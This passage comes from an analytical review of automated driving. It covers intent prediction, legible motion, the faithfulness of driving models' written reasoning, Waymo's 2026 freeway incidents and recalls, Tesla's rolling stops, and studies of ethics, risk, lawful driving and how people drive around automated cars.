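Cheng and colleagues report better safety and comfort than earlier methods, with no loss of traffic efficiency. They tested their method on simulated roads with two to four lanes, where programs drove the "human" cars in aggressive, normal or cautious styles. They define intent as the driver's next manoeuvre. The method does not represent commitments or signals separately, and it predicts what each driver will do next without accounting for how that would change with the automated car's own choice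 at the same moment. It also relies on the network's estimates of its own uncertainty. If the network wrongly gave a 99% chance that a patrol car would let the automated car past, the method would do little to hold the automated car back.

Waymo's ReD model instead narrows the possibilities by assuming that other drivers mostly follow the rules.

### Showing the car's own intent

Other people have to read the automated car as well. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two qualities that are easy to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. They treat this as another use of Bayes' rule:

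P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

Legible motion makes this probability rise early for the true goal, though the path is sometimes less efficient. Where the lane ends, a car that plans to wait can make that plan clear by slowing down well before it has to.

Slowing is a useful sign that a car will yield only if the car doesn't also slow for many other reasons. In the earlier calculation, 60% of yielding drivers slowed and only 15% of the others did. Suppose an automated car slows in 60% of the cases where it is going to yield, but also in 45% of the cases where it isn't, because of uncertainty about a shadow or a parked van. Seeing it slow then raises an observer's estimate that it will yield only from 50% to 57%. Caution that seems harmless therefore makes the car's movements hard for other people to interpret.

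An expert interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that pedestrians can take a car's slowing as a sign that it is yielding or inviting them to cross. A car may give this signal even if no one designed it to.

Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) found such misunderstandings on real roads. For *The Halting Problem*, they used videos uploaded by the public to study how road users settle who goes and who yields. The videos showed Waymo's cars and cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which was then driver assistance with a person at the wheel. The cars sometimes failed to yield when others expected them to. They also sometimes failed to go when someone had yielded to them, which left that person waiting.

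The videos show a kind of failure that doesn't appear in crash statistics. A car may correctly predict that another driver will stay stopped and still not treat the stop as an offer to let it go first. People tend to upload the drives that go wrong, so the videos can't show how often this happens. The software has also changed a great deal since they were recorded.

Lights could make an automated car's intentions clearer. In *eHMI for All* (2026), volunteers in virtual reality took the roles of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers and met an automated car with a light band on its front, sides and rear. The band starts blinking when the car has fully stopped. In one scene, the volunteer has to turn left at a junction without signs or lights, where a human-driven car is waiting on the right and the automated car is waiting opposite. German law sets the order, but each driver still needs to know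 that the others are following it. A light that starts only when the car has stopped can help with that, but not with a merge, where the driver behind needs to know the car's intentions several seconds earlier.

### What driving models write about their reasons

Some vision-language-action models write a short explanation before they produce a path. If a model writes that a pedestrian is waiting to cross and then slows, it may have represented the pedestrian's intent, or it may have learned to write plausible explanations and to drive well as two separate skills.

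*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that written reasoning had little to do with how the models it tested drove. The researchers trained several models on a large set of driving questions with written reasoning, which they built from nuPlan's recordings. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply. The models also gave most of their attention to that information, rather than to the reasoning, when producing a path.

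NVIDIA researchers tried to train a driving model to act in line with its stated reasoning. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), they wrote explanations that tied each driving decision to a cause in the scene, then used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its path matched its text. They report that this improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. The full model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths.

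These results are compatible, because a model's explanations may have little effect on its driving after ordinary training and more effect after training that rewards agreement between the two. But agreement alone doesn't prove that the explanation guides the path. A model could select braking first, then generate a matching reason and score just as well. To tell the difference, researchers would have to change the written explanation, for example from "the pedestrian is about to cross" to "the pedestrian is walking away", and see whether the path changes.

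### Closed lanes and a police traffic break

In November 2026, Waymo's failures on freeways brought these questions to regulators' attention. The company had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier, and its cars had already had trouble with roadworks. A recall report published by NHTSA describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into lanes under construction. Waymo suspended freeway driving. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

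The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones for construction. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

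Around the same time, another Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and hold back the traffic behind them, often by weaving slowly across the lanes, so that workers can clear the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video taken from the front row of traffic. Officers had closed lanes to remove debris. The Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, the officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line. Potter dates this to 6 November, while Rivers dates it to a day after the construction-zone incident, which would make it the 10th.

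On 11 November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The department cited the construction closure and the traffic break, and noted that the closure incident had come after earlier restrictions and fixes. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

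The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said that day it had also stopped freeway rides elsewhere while it evaluated the cars' performance. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Rides on surface streets continued. The company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

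Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one covering closed freeway lanes and the other covering junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November. The recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

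The company said that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that no car hit anything. It described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology and repeated that its cars reduce crashes caused by human impairment, distraction and error. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

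### What the failures say about intent

The incidents with cones are mostly evidence about recognition and priorities. Waymo gave those as the causes in the spring, and Wilkins quotes an official description of the autumn fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Cones express someone's intention that drivers stay out, but a car can obey them by treating a row of cones as a wall, without representing why anyone put them there.

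The traffic break is closer to the dispute. The opening beside the patrol cars was physically free, and a forecast of their movement alone might have left it free, but the officers meant for no one to use it. The video can't show what went wrong in the software, and Waymo's public statements don't settle it. The software may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow traffic. It may have recognised them as emergency vehicles and tried to get out of their way, as Waymo's cars had done with school buses. Or it may have classed the situation correctly and still given too much weight to making progress. Each explanation would call for a different repair.

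Human drivers seem to manage such events with very little experience of them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan writes that he had never heard of a traffic break when he first met one in California. He was confused, but he saw police swerving ahead with their lights on and stayed behind them. He argues that driving is a social activity and that people work out an order among themselves when the usual rules stop applying. One driver's recollection is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it is a clear example of someone responding correctly to what the police intended without having seen the manoeuvre before.

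The collision at the hand-directed junction raises a different problem, that of remembering an instruction. An officer's instruction to stop still holds when a lorry passes between the officer and the car. A policy that responds only to visible gestures may stop following the instruction while the officer is hidden, so it needs some memory of the officer's last instruction. The published account is too short to show whether this is what happened.

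Supporters of learning can fairly argue that these failures reflect a shortage of examples. The 11 closed-lane incidents occurred over 40 days in which Waymo probably gave close to three million rides, although most of those may not have used a freeway. Traffic breaks are also rare, and more recordings or simulations of them might fix the behaviour. Waymo's system also combines learned models with separate checks, so its failures don't show what learning alone can do.

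But the same rarity is a problem for the claim that good prediction is enough. Although a badly wrong prediction adds a lot to the training loss for that example, it hardly changes the average if such examples come up only once in a million. A network can predict traffic very well overall and still be wrong about the few situations in which purpose matters most. Developers have to look for those situations deliberately, which limits them to the ones they think of.

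### Tests that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would keep the movement the same and change its meaning. Researchers could show a policy two scenes in which a vehicle ahead weaves slowly across the lanes along the same path, with a patrol car with its lights on in one and a lorry with a shifting load in the other. A policy that relied on movement alone would treat them alike. The test should also include cases the policy hasn't trained on, such as foreign police cars or a farmer holding back traffic while cattle cross. Otherwise the policy could pass by memorising what an American patrol car looks like.

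Testing influence requires people who can react. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's idea of having volunteers drive alongside a policy in virtual reality would also work here if the researchers chose at random whether the policy's car goes or waits. This would remove the confounding in ordinary recordings, where the car's choice can depend on what the other driver has already decided. The researchers would use the policy's prediction model to predict the person's response to each choice in advance, then compare the predictions with what people did. A model that had learned only from successful merges would overestimate how often people make room.

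Such a trial should also ask the volunteers what they thought the car was going to do, because a car might correctly infer what other people intend even when they can't tell what it will do. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) proposes a framework for evaluating interaction-aware cars that takes the human driver into account.

For cars already on the road, the most useful evidence is in the companies' records. A regulator could ask what the software predicted each patrol car would do in the seconds before the self-driving car edged towards the gap, how much confidence it assigned to that prediction, and which other plans it rejected. Waymo's cars can't return to the freeways until the company satisfies California that they can respond to emergency vehicles, so the DMV is in a good position to ask.

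If learned policies passed these tests in unfamiliar situations, it would matter little on the road whether we called that understanding. Engineers would have to write rules for the intentions the policies missed if they passed only in situations like those in their training, starting with a rule against overtaking a patrol car that is holding back traffic.

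## What driving data can teach about right conduct

Driving software can predict other people's intentions accurately and still endanger them. It may correctly predict that a cyclist will ride straight on, then pass 30 centimetres from her because many drivers in its training data did the same. Critics of imitation learning doubt that recordings of ordinary drivers can teach a car to treat people well.

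### The argument against learning ethics from recordings

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. A policy trained to copy drivers does what drivers do.
2. Drivers often do things they would not defend, such as speeding past a school or following too closely.
3. Recordings do not mark which of these actions were wrong.

If all three are true, the policy learns bad habits along with good ones, because the training loss gives a driver who cuts off a pedestrian the same weight as one who stops.

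Developers can reply that a policy copies only the drivers they choose to train it on. Tesla has filtered its data for good driving, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, the company's chief executive (quoted in Greenspun, 2023). Human graders watched clips from customers' cars, and Tesla kept those in which the driver had handled the situation well. Musk told the graders to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Waymo's scaling study relied on trained safety drivers, which is another way to choose good examples.

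Most of what drivers do is decent, although they also do things they would not defend. They slow down near children, wait for someone who is struggling to park and move over for cyclists. Much of this goes beyond what the law requires, and a car can learn it from recordings. Musk made this point while showing a learned version of Tesla's software passing a cyclist. In remarks quoted by EV-a2z, he said the car was "just doing what people do" and that no line of code instructed it to leave room.

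As for the missing marks, people can add them. One method shows raters two ways of handling the same situation and asks which is better. A reward model then learns a score r for each, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a wide pass around a cyclist scores 3 and a close pass scores 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer the wide pass 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy to get high scores.

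*RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out that even when a driver behaves well, the recorded path does not identify the traffic light or stop line that made the action correct. The study therefore trains the network to report the state of the light and the stop line as well as to plan a path. This helps the network connect stopping with the light, but it can't correct a recording in which the driver ran a red light.

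These replies show that imitation can produce better conduct than the average driver's. They also mean that part of the ethics comes from whoever wrote the graders' instructions. Supporters of imitation can accept this, because the graders' judgements are human data too. But people outside the company can't examine those judgements unless it publishes them.

### Rolling stops

Traffic law is a useful test of the argument because people can agree more easily on whether a car broke the law than on whether it was driven considerately. The best-known example is Tesla's rolling stop, although it began as a programmed feature rather than a learned behaviour.

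In October 2020, Tesla updated its driver assistance system, then called FSD Beta, to let cars pass through all-way stops without stopping, although every driver must stop at these junctions. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this. The owner had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h). Visibility had to be good, and the system had to detect no relevant pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars near the junction. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped completely.

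Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then recalled 53,822 cars to disable a feature that let them roll through stop signs. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Musk said there had been "no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 miles an hour and continued if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022).

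The conditions make this a reasonable defence, and 15 months without a known crash gives it some support, though Tesla did not report how many rolling stops its cars had made. But the conditions depend on what the software detects. If it misses a child, a full stop gives the car and its supervising driver more time to notice, and a car that stops only when it has detected someone would not make that stop.

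In February 2023, Tesla recalled nearly 363,000 cars because their driving software could behave unsafely at junctions, including by not stopping completely, and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). The recall is poor evidence about the effects of imitating human drivers, because version 11 of the software still contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code, according to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023).

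The learned habit appeared with version 12, which Tesla trained on videos from customers' cars. Musk streamed a drive with it in August 2023. At one stop sign, the car slowed but rolled over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

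Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* describes the 0.5% as the share of drivers who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. A driver who stops fully at nine signs out of ten would then belong to the other 99.5%, so full stops may be fairly common in the data.

If only 0.5% of stops are full stops, ordinary filtering won't help much. Suppose graders reject 80% of the clips that contain a fault and 5% of those that don't. A fault in 10% of the original clips would then appear in 2.3% of the remaining clips, but rolling stops would fall only from 99.5% to 97.7%. Without filtering, Tesla would have to give each full stop about 1,800 times the weight of a rolling stop for full stops to make up 90% of the training signal. Graders looking for five-star service might not reject rolling stops anyway, since few passengers would complain about them.

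Neither Kothari nor Notebookcheck describes Tesla searching its recordings for the rare drivers who stopped completely, though some retellings include such a search. It would be an obvious solution, but Tesla could also have staged the examples or created them in simulation.

Version 12 therefore supports both sides to some extent. The critics were right that a copying system would pick up a habit that most drivers share. But the developers could train against the habit once they knew about it, and they knew because the law already defined it as a fault and a regulator was enforcing that law.

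### Driving profiles and the federal investigation

Tesla lets owners choose a profile that sets how assertively the system drives. The profiles controlled the rolling stop, among other things. By late 2025, the choices were Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Mad Max drove faster and changed lanes more often than Hurry.

These profiles divide responsibility awkwardly. The owner picks a profile, but Tesla decides what each one permits, and the pedestrians and other drivers who bear some of the risk have no say. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a faster profile copies the habits of faster drivers or changes a setting that engineers wrote.

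On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2.88 million vehicles. By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These described cars running red lights, entering oncoming lanes and going straight from turn-only lanes. The agency also asked whether the system warned the supervising driver in time to prevent such errors.

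Tesla asked for more time, partly because a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, many of them probably irrelevant. NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for some answers to 23 February. The investigation was still running in March, when Electrek listed it alongside separate inquiries into the system's performance in poor visibility and into Tesla's crash reporting. It seems to have had no outcome by early December 2026.

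Most of the alleged violations don't look like habits copied from human drivers. Few people regularly drive into oncoming lanes or go straight on from a turning lane, so it is more likely that the system failed to recognise signals and markings. If so, these cases are better evidence about the system's competence than about the ethics of copying people.

Speeding is a better test because people routinely do it. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for exceeding the limit in active school zones, linking to three videos as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes. The agency is deciding whether to grant the petition and has not found that the allegation is true. If it is, investigators would still need to determine whether the software missed the lower limit or had learned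 to exceed it as drivers do.

### When everyone breaks the rule

The best case for breaking a traffic rule is that obeying it when others don't can be dangerous. Suppose traffic on a motorway with a limit of 100 km/h is moving at 115 km/h, with 20 vehicles per kilometre. A car that keeps to the limit is 15 km/h slower than the rest, so about 300 vehicles an hour have to pass it, or one every 12 seconds. Many of those drivers must change lanes, and some will notice the slower car late. A car that matches the speed of traffic avoids most of these encounters and does what the drivers behind it expect.

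This argument has limits. At 115 km/h the car has about 32% more energy to lose in a crash than at 100 km/h. The car may also be able to keep to the limit in the slow lane, among lorries, without getting in many people's way. The argument applies only where the difference in speed causes the danger, so it doesn't justify rolling through an empty junction or speeding past a school, where the people at risk are often on foot.

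The number of cars also matters, because a company that programs or trains a fleet to speed makes that choice for thousands of cars at once, while a speeding driver makes it for one car on one day. The fleet's cars become part of the traffic that everyone else is keeping up with. If they obeyed the limit instead, traffic might slow as their numbers grew, which would weaken the reason for speeding.

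"Everyone does it" can also excuse plainly bad conduct, as when a Waymo car and five human drivers all passed the same stopped school bus. If a speed limit is so low that obeying it causes crashes, lawmakers can raise it or allow automated cars a small margin in dense traffic. Either change would apply only where it was justified, while a tolerance for speeding learned from recordings might spread to other roads.

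### The Moral Machine

Public debate about the ethics of automated cars has often centred on crashes that the car can't avoid. The best-known study is *The Moral Machine Experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). They built an online game in which a car's brakes have failed and the player chooses who dies by deciding whether the car stays on course or swerves. The possible victims vary in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. By varying these details, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected players' choices.

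The game collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest general preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young people over old ones. These preferences varied in strength across cultures. The preference for the young, for instance, was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Players chose to take part, and many were young men, so the results do not represent the world's population.

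Critics usually object that such choices almost never occur. For one to arise, a car would have to be unable to stop but still able to steer precisely, and its software would have to predict who would die on each path. A car with that much control and information could usually have slowed earlier. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, warn that attention to rare dilemmas can obscure everyday ethical decisions, such as how much distance to keep and when to yield.

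Votes also don't establish what anyone has a duty to do. If most players would rather save an executive than a homeless person, that doesn't give engineers a reason to build the preference into a car. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected distinctions based on personal features such as age and sex in 2017. People's preferences are also inconsistent. Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016 that people favoured cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but were less keen to ride in one.

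The survey is still useful evidence of what the public would find outrageous, which governments need to know before they write rules, but it can't establish which rules are right.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to get ethics from people's votes. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios with an unavoidable collision and had two people with no training in ethics compare possible responses. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained a policy on a mixture of that reward and fixed safety terms. In testing, the policy chose the action with the fewest casualties only 42.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a version trained without the preferences.

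The researchers conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the policy learned this from them. But two raters are far too few to show what people in general prefer. The policy also swerved right in some scenarios but never left, even though swerving left would have minimised casualties in half of them. It's hard to see a moral reason for that difference, so it seems at least as likely to come from a fault in training as from human ethics.

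### A cyclist and an oncoming lorry

Everyday driving distributes small risks among people, usually without anyone choosing who will be harmed. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist as a lorry approaches from the other direction. When all three are side by side, the gap between the cyclist and the lorry will be 3.4 metres. The car is 2.1 metres wide, which leaves 1.3 metres to divide between its two sides.

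The car could pass 0.3 metres from the cyclist and 1 metre from the lorry, or 0.8 metres from the cyclist and 0.5 from the lorry. It could also wait seven seconds for the lorry to go by and then move well out. Britain's Highway Code advises leaving a cyclist at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 miles an hour, and the car cannot do that while the lorry is alongside.

Suppose that a million repetitions of each manoeuvre would cause these numbers of serious injuries:

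| Manoeuvre | To the cyclist | To the car's passenger | Total | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 20 | 1 | 21 | None |
| Pass closer to the lorry | 5 | 10 | 15 | None |
| Wait, then pass wide | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If a car has to pass between a cyclist and a lorry without waiting, its passenger is safest close to the cyclist. Moving towards the lorry lowers the total risk but puts more of it on the passenger. People can disagree about which position is fairer. One view is that the passenger should accept more risk because the car creates the danger and protects them from it.

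Waiting is safer for both people, so the conflict between them disappears and the only drawback is delay. Compared with the close pass, waiting prevents about 20 serious injuries per million manoeuvres and adds seven million seconds of delay, or about four days for each injury prevented. A planner that squeezed past the cyclist to save time would be weighting a serious injury below four days of delay, whether or not anyone had written that value down.

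A system trained to imitate human drivers could easily learn to pass cyclists too closely. In 10,000 recordings of close passes, the expected number of serious injuries is 0.2, so the data would probably contain none, and every pass would look like a success. The cyclist's fear would appear in the recording only if she wobbled or braked.

An explicit measure of risk can correct for this, as in the planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built around weighted costs. Li and Okhrin adapted those costs for reinforcement learning. Their policy learns to drive efficiently while keeping its total risk cost below a limit. In simplified form, training maximises

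reward − λ × (risk cost − limit)

and raises λ whenever the cost goes over the limit, so that risk counts for more until the policy complies. Dangerous moments were rare in the data, so the researchers also replayed them more often during training. Without this step, the policy did not learn to stay within the limit.

They trained the policy on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. These are the average risk scores, with the strictest limit for the two versions that had one:

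| What training counted as a risk cost | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk to own car only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Risk to everyone | 0.071 | 0.029 |

In one test scene, similar to the lorry example, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The version without a risk term began to overtake with very little room, while the version that accounted for everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist.

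Most of the reduction in risk to others came from making the car protect itself, probably because avoiding a collision helps both sides. Counting other people's risk helped further, but how much it helped depended on the limit, and scores varied widely between scenes. The researchers tested the policy with the same kind of risk formula they had used to train it, and compared it only with variants of their own system. They did not show whether the policy treated cyclists better than the human drivers in the recordings did.

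### Tests of lawful driving

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether learned planners obey the law. It placed 34 kinds of traffic sign on simulated streets based on maps of Moscow and created situations that favoured breaking the rule, for example by making the forbidden road the shortest route.

Planners with no explicit access to the rules obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. The imitation planner scored 5.9%, and two planners trained by reward scored 2.9% and 3.2%, so the failure was not limited to imitation. A planner trained either way can't be expected to obey a sign it doesn't receive as an input.

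Smirnova and colleagues then retrained the imitation planner on law-abiding drives and gave it the signs as input. Its score rose to 72.3%, and most of the remaining failures were drives that obeyed the sign but did not reach the destination. When the researchers hid which sign was which, compliance in a smaller test fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the planner was using the signs.

This is strong evidence that imitation can teach lawful driving when the examples are lawful. But the examples came from other planners, which the researchers had forced to obey the law with commands such as braking hard before a stop line. Programmers had first written the law into code, and the network learned it by copying the driving that resulted.

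In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) found that a high overall score can hide a serious fault. They trained a policy to imitate a simulated driver that followed programmed rules, then checked its actions against parts of Britain's Highway Code. The policy passed 92.9% of the checks but never slowed when it had to give way to pedestrians. It also drove too fast for icy roads more than half the time.

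The researchers then trained the policy further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following the rules and penalising it for departing from the simulated driver's actions. The best version slowed for pedestrians every time and passed 97.6% of all checks. It also braked more often. These tests were open-loop, and the program that checked the rules had also supplied the reward, so the result shows that the policy learned to satisfy the checker. No one yet knows how well it would behave around real pedestrians.

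*REBAR* (2026) proposes an ethics score for all kinds of autonomous systems, in which a language model helps estimate how ethically difficult each test is. A single score could hide poor performance on a particular duty, so developers would also need to publish results for each duty.

### Separating the data from the filter

An experiment could show how much good conduct comes from the recordings and how much from the people who select them. Researchers would train one policy on unfiltered recordings of human driving and another on the same recordings after graders had removed clips with certain faults, such as rolling stops and tailgating. The graders would ignore other faults, including close passes of cyclists. A third policy would learn from the unfiltered recordings and written rules.

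If the filtered policy also left cyclists more room, it would have learned something general about careful driving, perhaps because drivers who keep their distance from cars tend to do the same with bicycles. That would be good evidence in favour of imitation. If filtering reduced only the faults the graders looked for, developers would have to identify each duty in advance, much as they do when they write rules.

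For cars already on the road, regulators could ask companies how much room each car left when passing a cyclist and how long it waited first. They could compare the figures with those of careful human drivers on the same streets. A fleet that passes 10,000 cyclists provides 10,000 measurements, even if no cyclist is hurt. Companies could also publish the instructions they give their graders, so people outside the car could see what the companies count as good driving and object if they disagree.

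## How people drive around automated cars

Nearly all the human driving that automated cars learn from took place among other human drivers. A policy trained on it may fit in well until people notice that the car is automated and start to drive differently around it.

When a lane ends, a driver in the through lane may see sensors on the roof of the car merging beside her. She may hang back if she distrusts it, or close a gap she would have left for a human driver if she expects it to give way. After months of driving among automated cars, she may also pick up some of their habits and use them with everyone. Any of these changes would make older recordings a worse guide to her behaviour.

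### Following an automated car

Most of the research is about following distance. The usual measure is time headway, the time between the car in front passing a point and the next car reaching it.

Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) used Waymo's public recordings of real traffic. People kept an average headway of 2.23 seconds behind Waymo's cars and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven ones, according to a review by Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*. A year later, Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, seemed to find the opposite in recordings from the same source. They extracted 264 cases of a person following a Waymo car and 1,376 of a person following another person, each at least 15 seconds long. A program then sorted most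 of the drivers into aggressive and non-aggressive groups. Both groups kept longer headways behind the Waymo cars, but combining them removes the difference:

| | Behind a Waymo car | Behind a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive drivers | 2.75 s (89 drivers) | 2.69 s (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive drivers | 2.24 s (112 drivers) | 1.98 s (358 drivers) |
| Both groups together | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

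The program classed 56% of the drivers behind Waymo cars as aggressive, but only 29% of the others. It appears to have sorted the two sets separately, so "aggressive" may not mean the same thing in both. The combined figures are therefore the safer comparison. Together, the two studies suggest that people follow Waymo's cars slightly more closely, by at most 0.15 seconds, or about 2 metres at 50 km/h.

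The average effect can be small even when individual drivers react strongly. Reddy's group also reviews a field test by Zhao and colleagues (2020) with ten drivers in China. When the automated car was recognisable, drivers who believed in the technology followed it more closely and sceptics left more room. When it looked like any other car, the drivers followed it as they would a human-driven one.

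Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, found a similar split on a public road in the Netherlands. They asked 18 men to drive their own cars near a Toyota Prius, which the same professional drove throughout. In some runs, the Prius carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. All 18 said they could tell the two versions apart. Half followed the "automated" car more closely than the ordinary one and half left more room, so there was no significant difference overall.

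Simulator studies also conflict. In *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles* (Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi, 2022), drivers could not tell automated cars from human-driven ones by sight. On a main highway, their average headway rose from 3 seconds in human traffic to 3.5 seconds among automated cars. On slip roads it fell from 2.3 seconds to 1.3, perhaps because the traffic there was denser. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah varied the lead car's looks and driving style separately, and found that people left less room behind automated cars both when moving and when stopped.

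Automated cars can also make the traffic behind them steadier, even when drivers don't recognise them as automated. Mahdinia and colleagues (2021) analysed a test in which nine Americans followed a car that reproduced the speeds of either an automated car or a human driver. Their speed varied about 19% less when they followed the automated pattern, probably because they had less to react to.

However, drivers may recognise an automated car even if it is unmarked. In *Human driver reaction to L3 vehicles in mixed traffic*, Stange, Kühn and Vollrath (2020) had 51 people drive in a simulator among cars with a correct label, a wrong label or none. The drivers identified the automated cars by their behaviour, which included keeping long gaps and slowing down exactly at a speed limit sign. The drivers felt as safe around these cars as around human drivers.

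### Cutting in

Changing lanes in front of another car tests more directly whether people expect it to give way. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 of Waymo's public recordings and found 706 such lane changes in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
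|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in the median gap remained when the researchers compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. But the smallest gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo car, which does not fit the simple explanation that people bully it. More than nine in ten drivers were travelling at least as fast as the car they moved in front of, so the gap was usually steady or growing at that moment. This contradicts the researchers' description of drivers as closing on the Waymo car faster.

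Waymo's cars may simply leave more usable space. If a driver needs 7 metres, that can't be observed behind a car that leaves her only 4. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from a change in the gaps drivers will accept. Their distances also need checking. They report a median smallest distance during the manoeuvre of 12.1 metres, which is more than the median gap at the start. That is impossible if both are measured from bumper to bumper.

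It isn't certain that software was driving, either. Cornelisse and colleagues, who also used Waymo's public data, describe an expert at the wheel of the Waymo car. Where that was the case, other people were reacting to a car that looked automated but was driven by a person. The same doubt applies to the two studies of following distance by Wen and colleagues.

### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of a journal article that appeared in print in 2018, applied the game to pedestrians and cars. Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing together, with these payoffs (the pedestrian's first):

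| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

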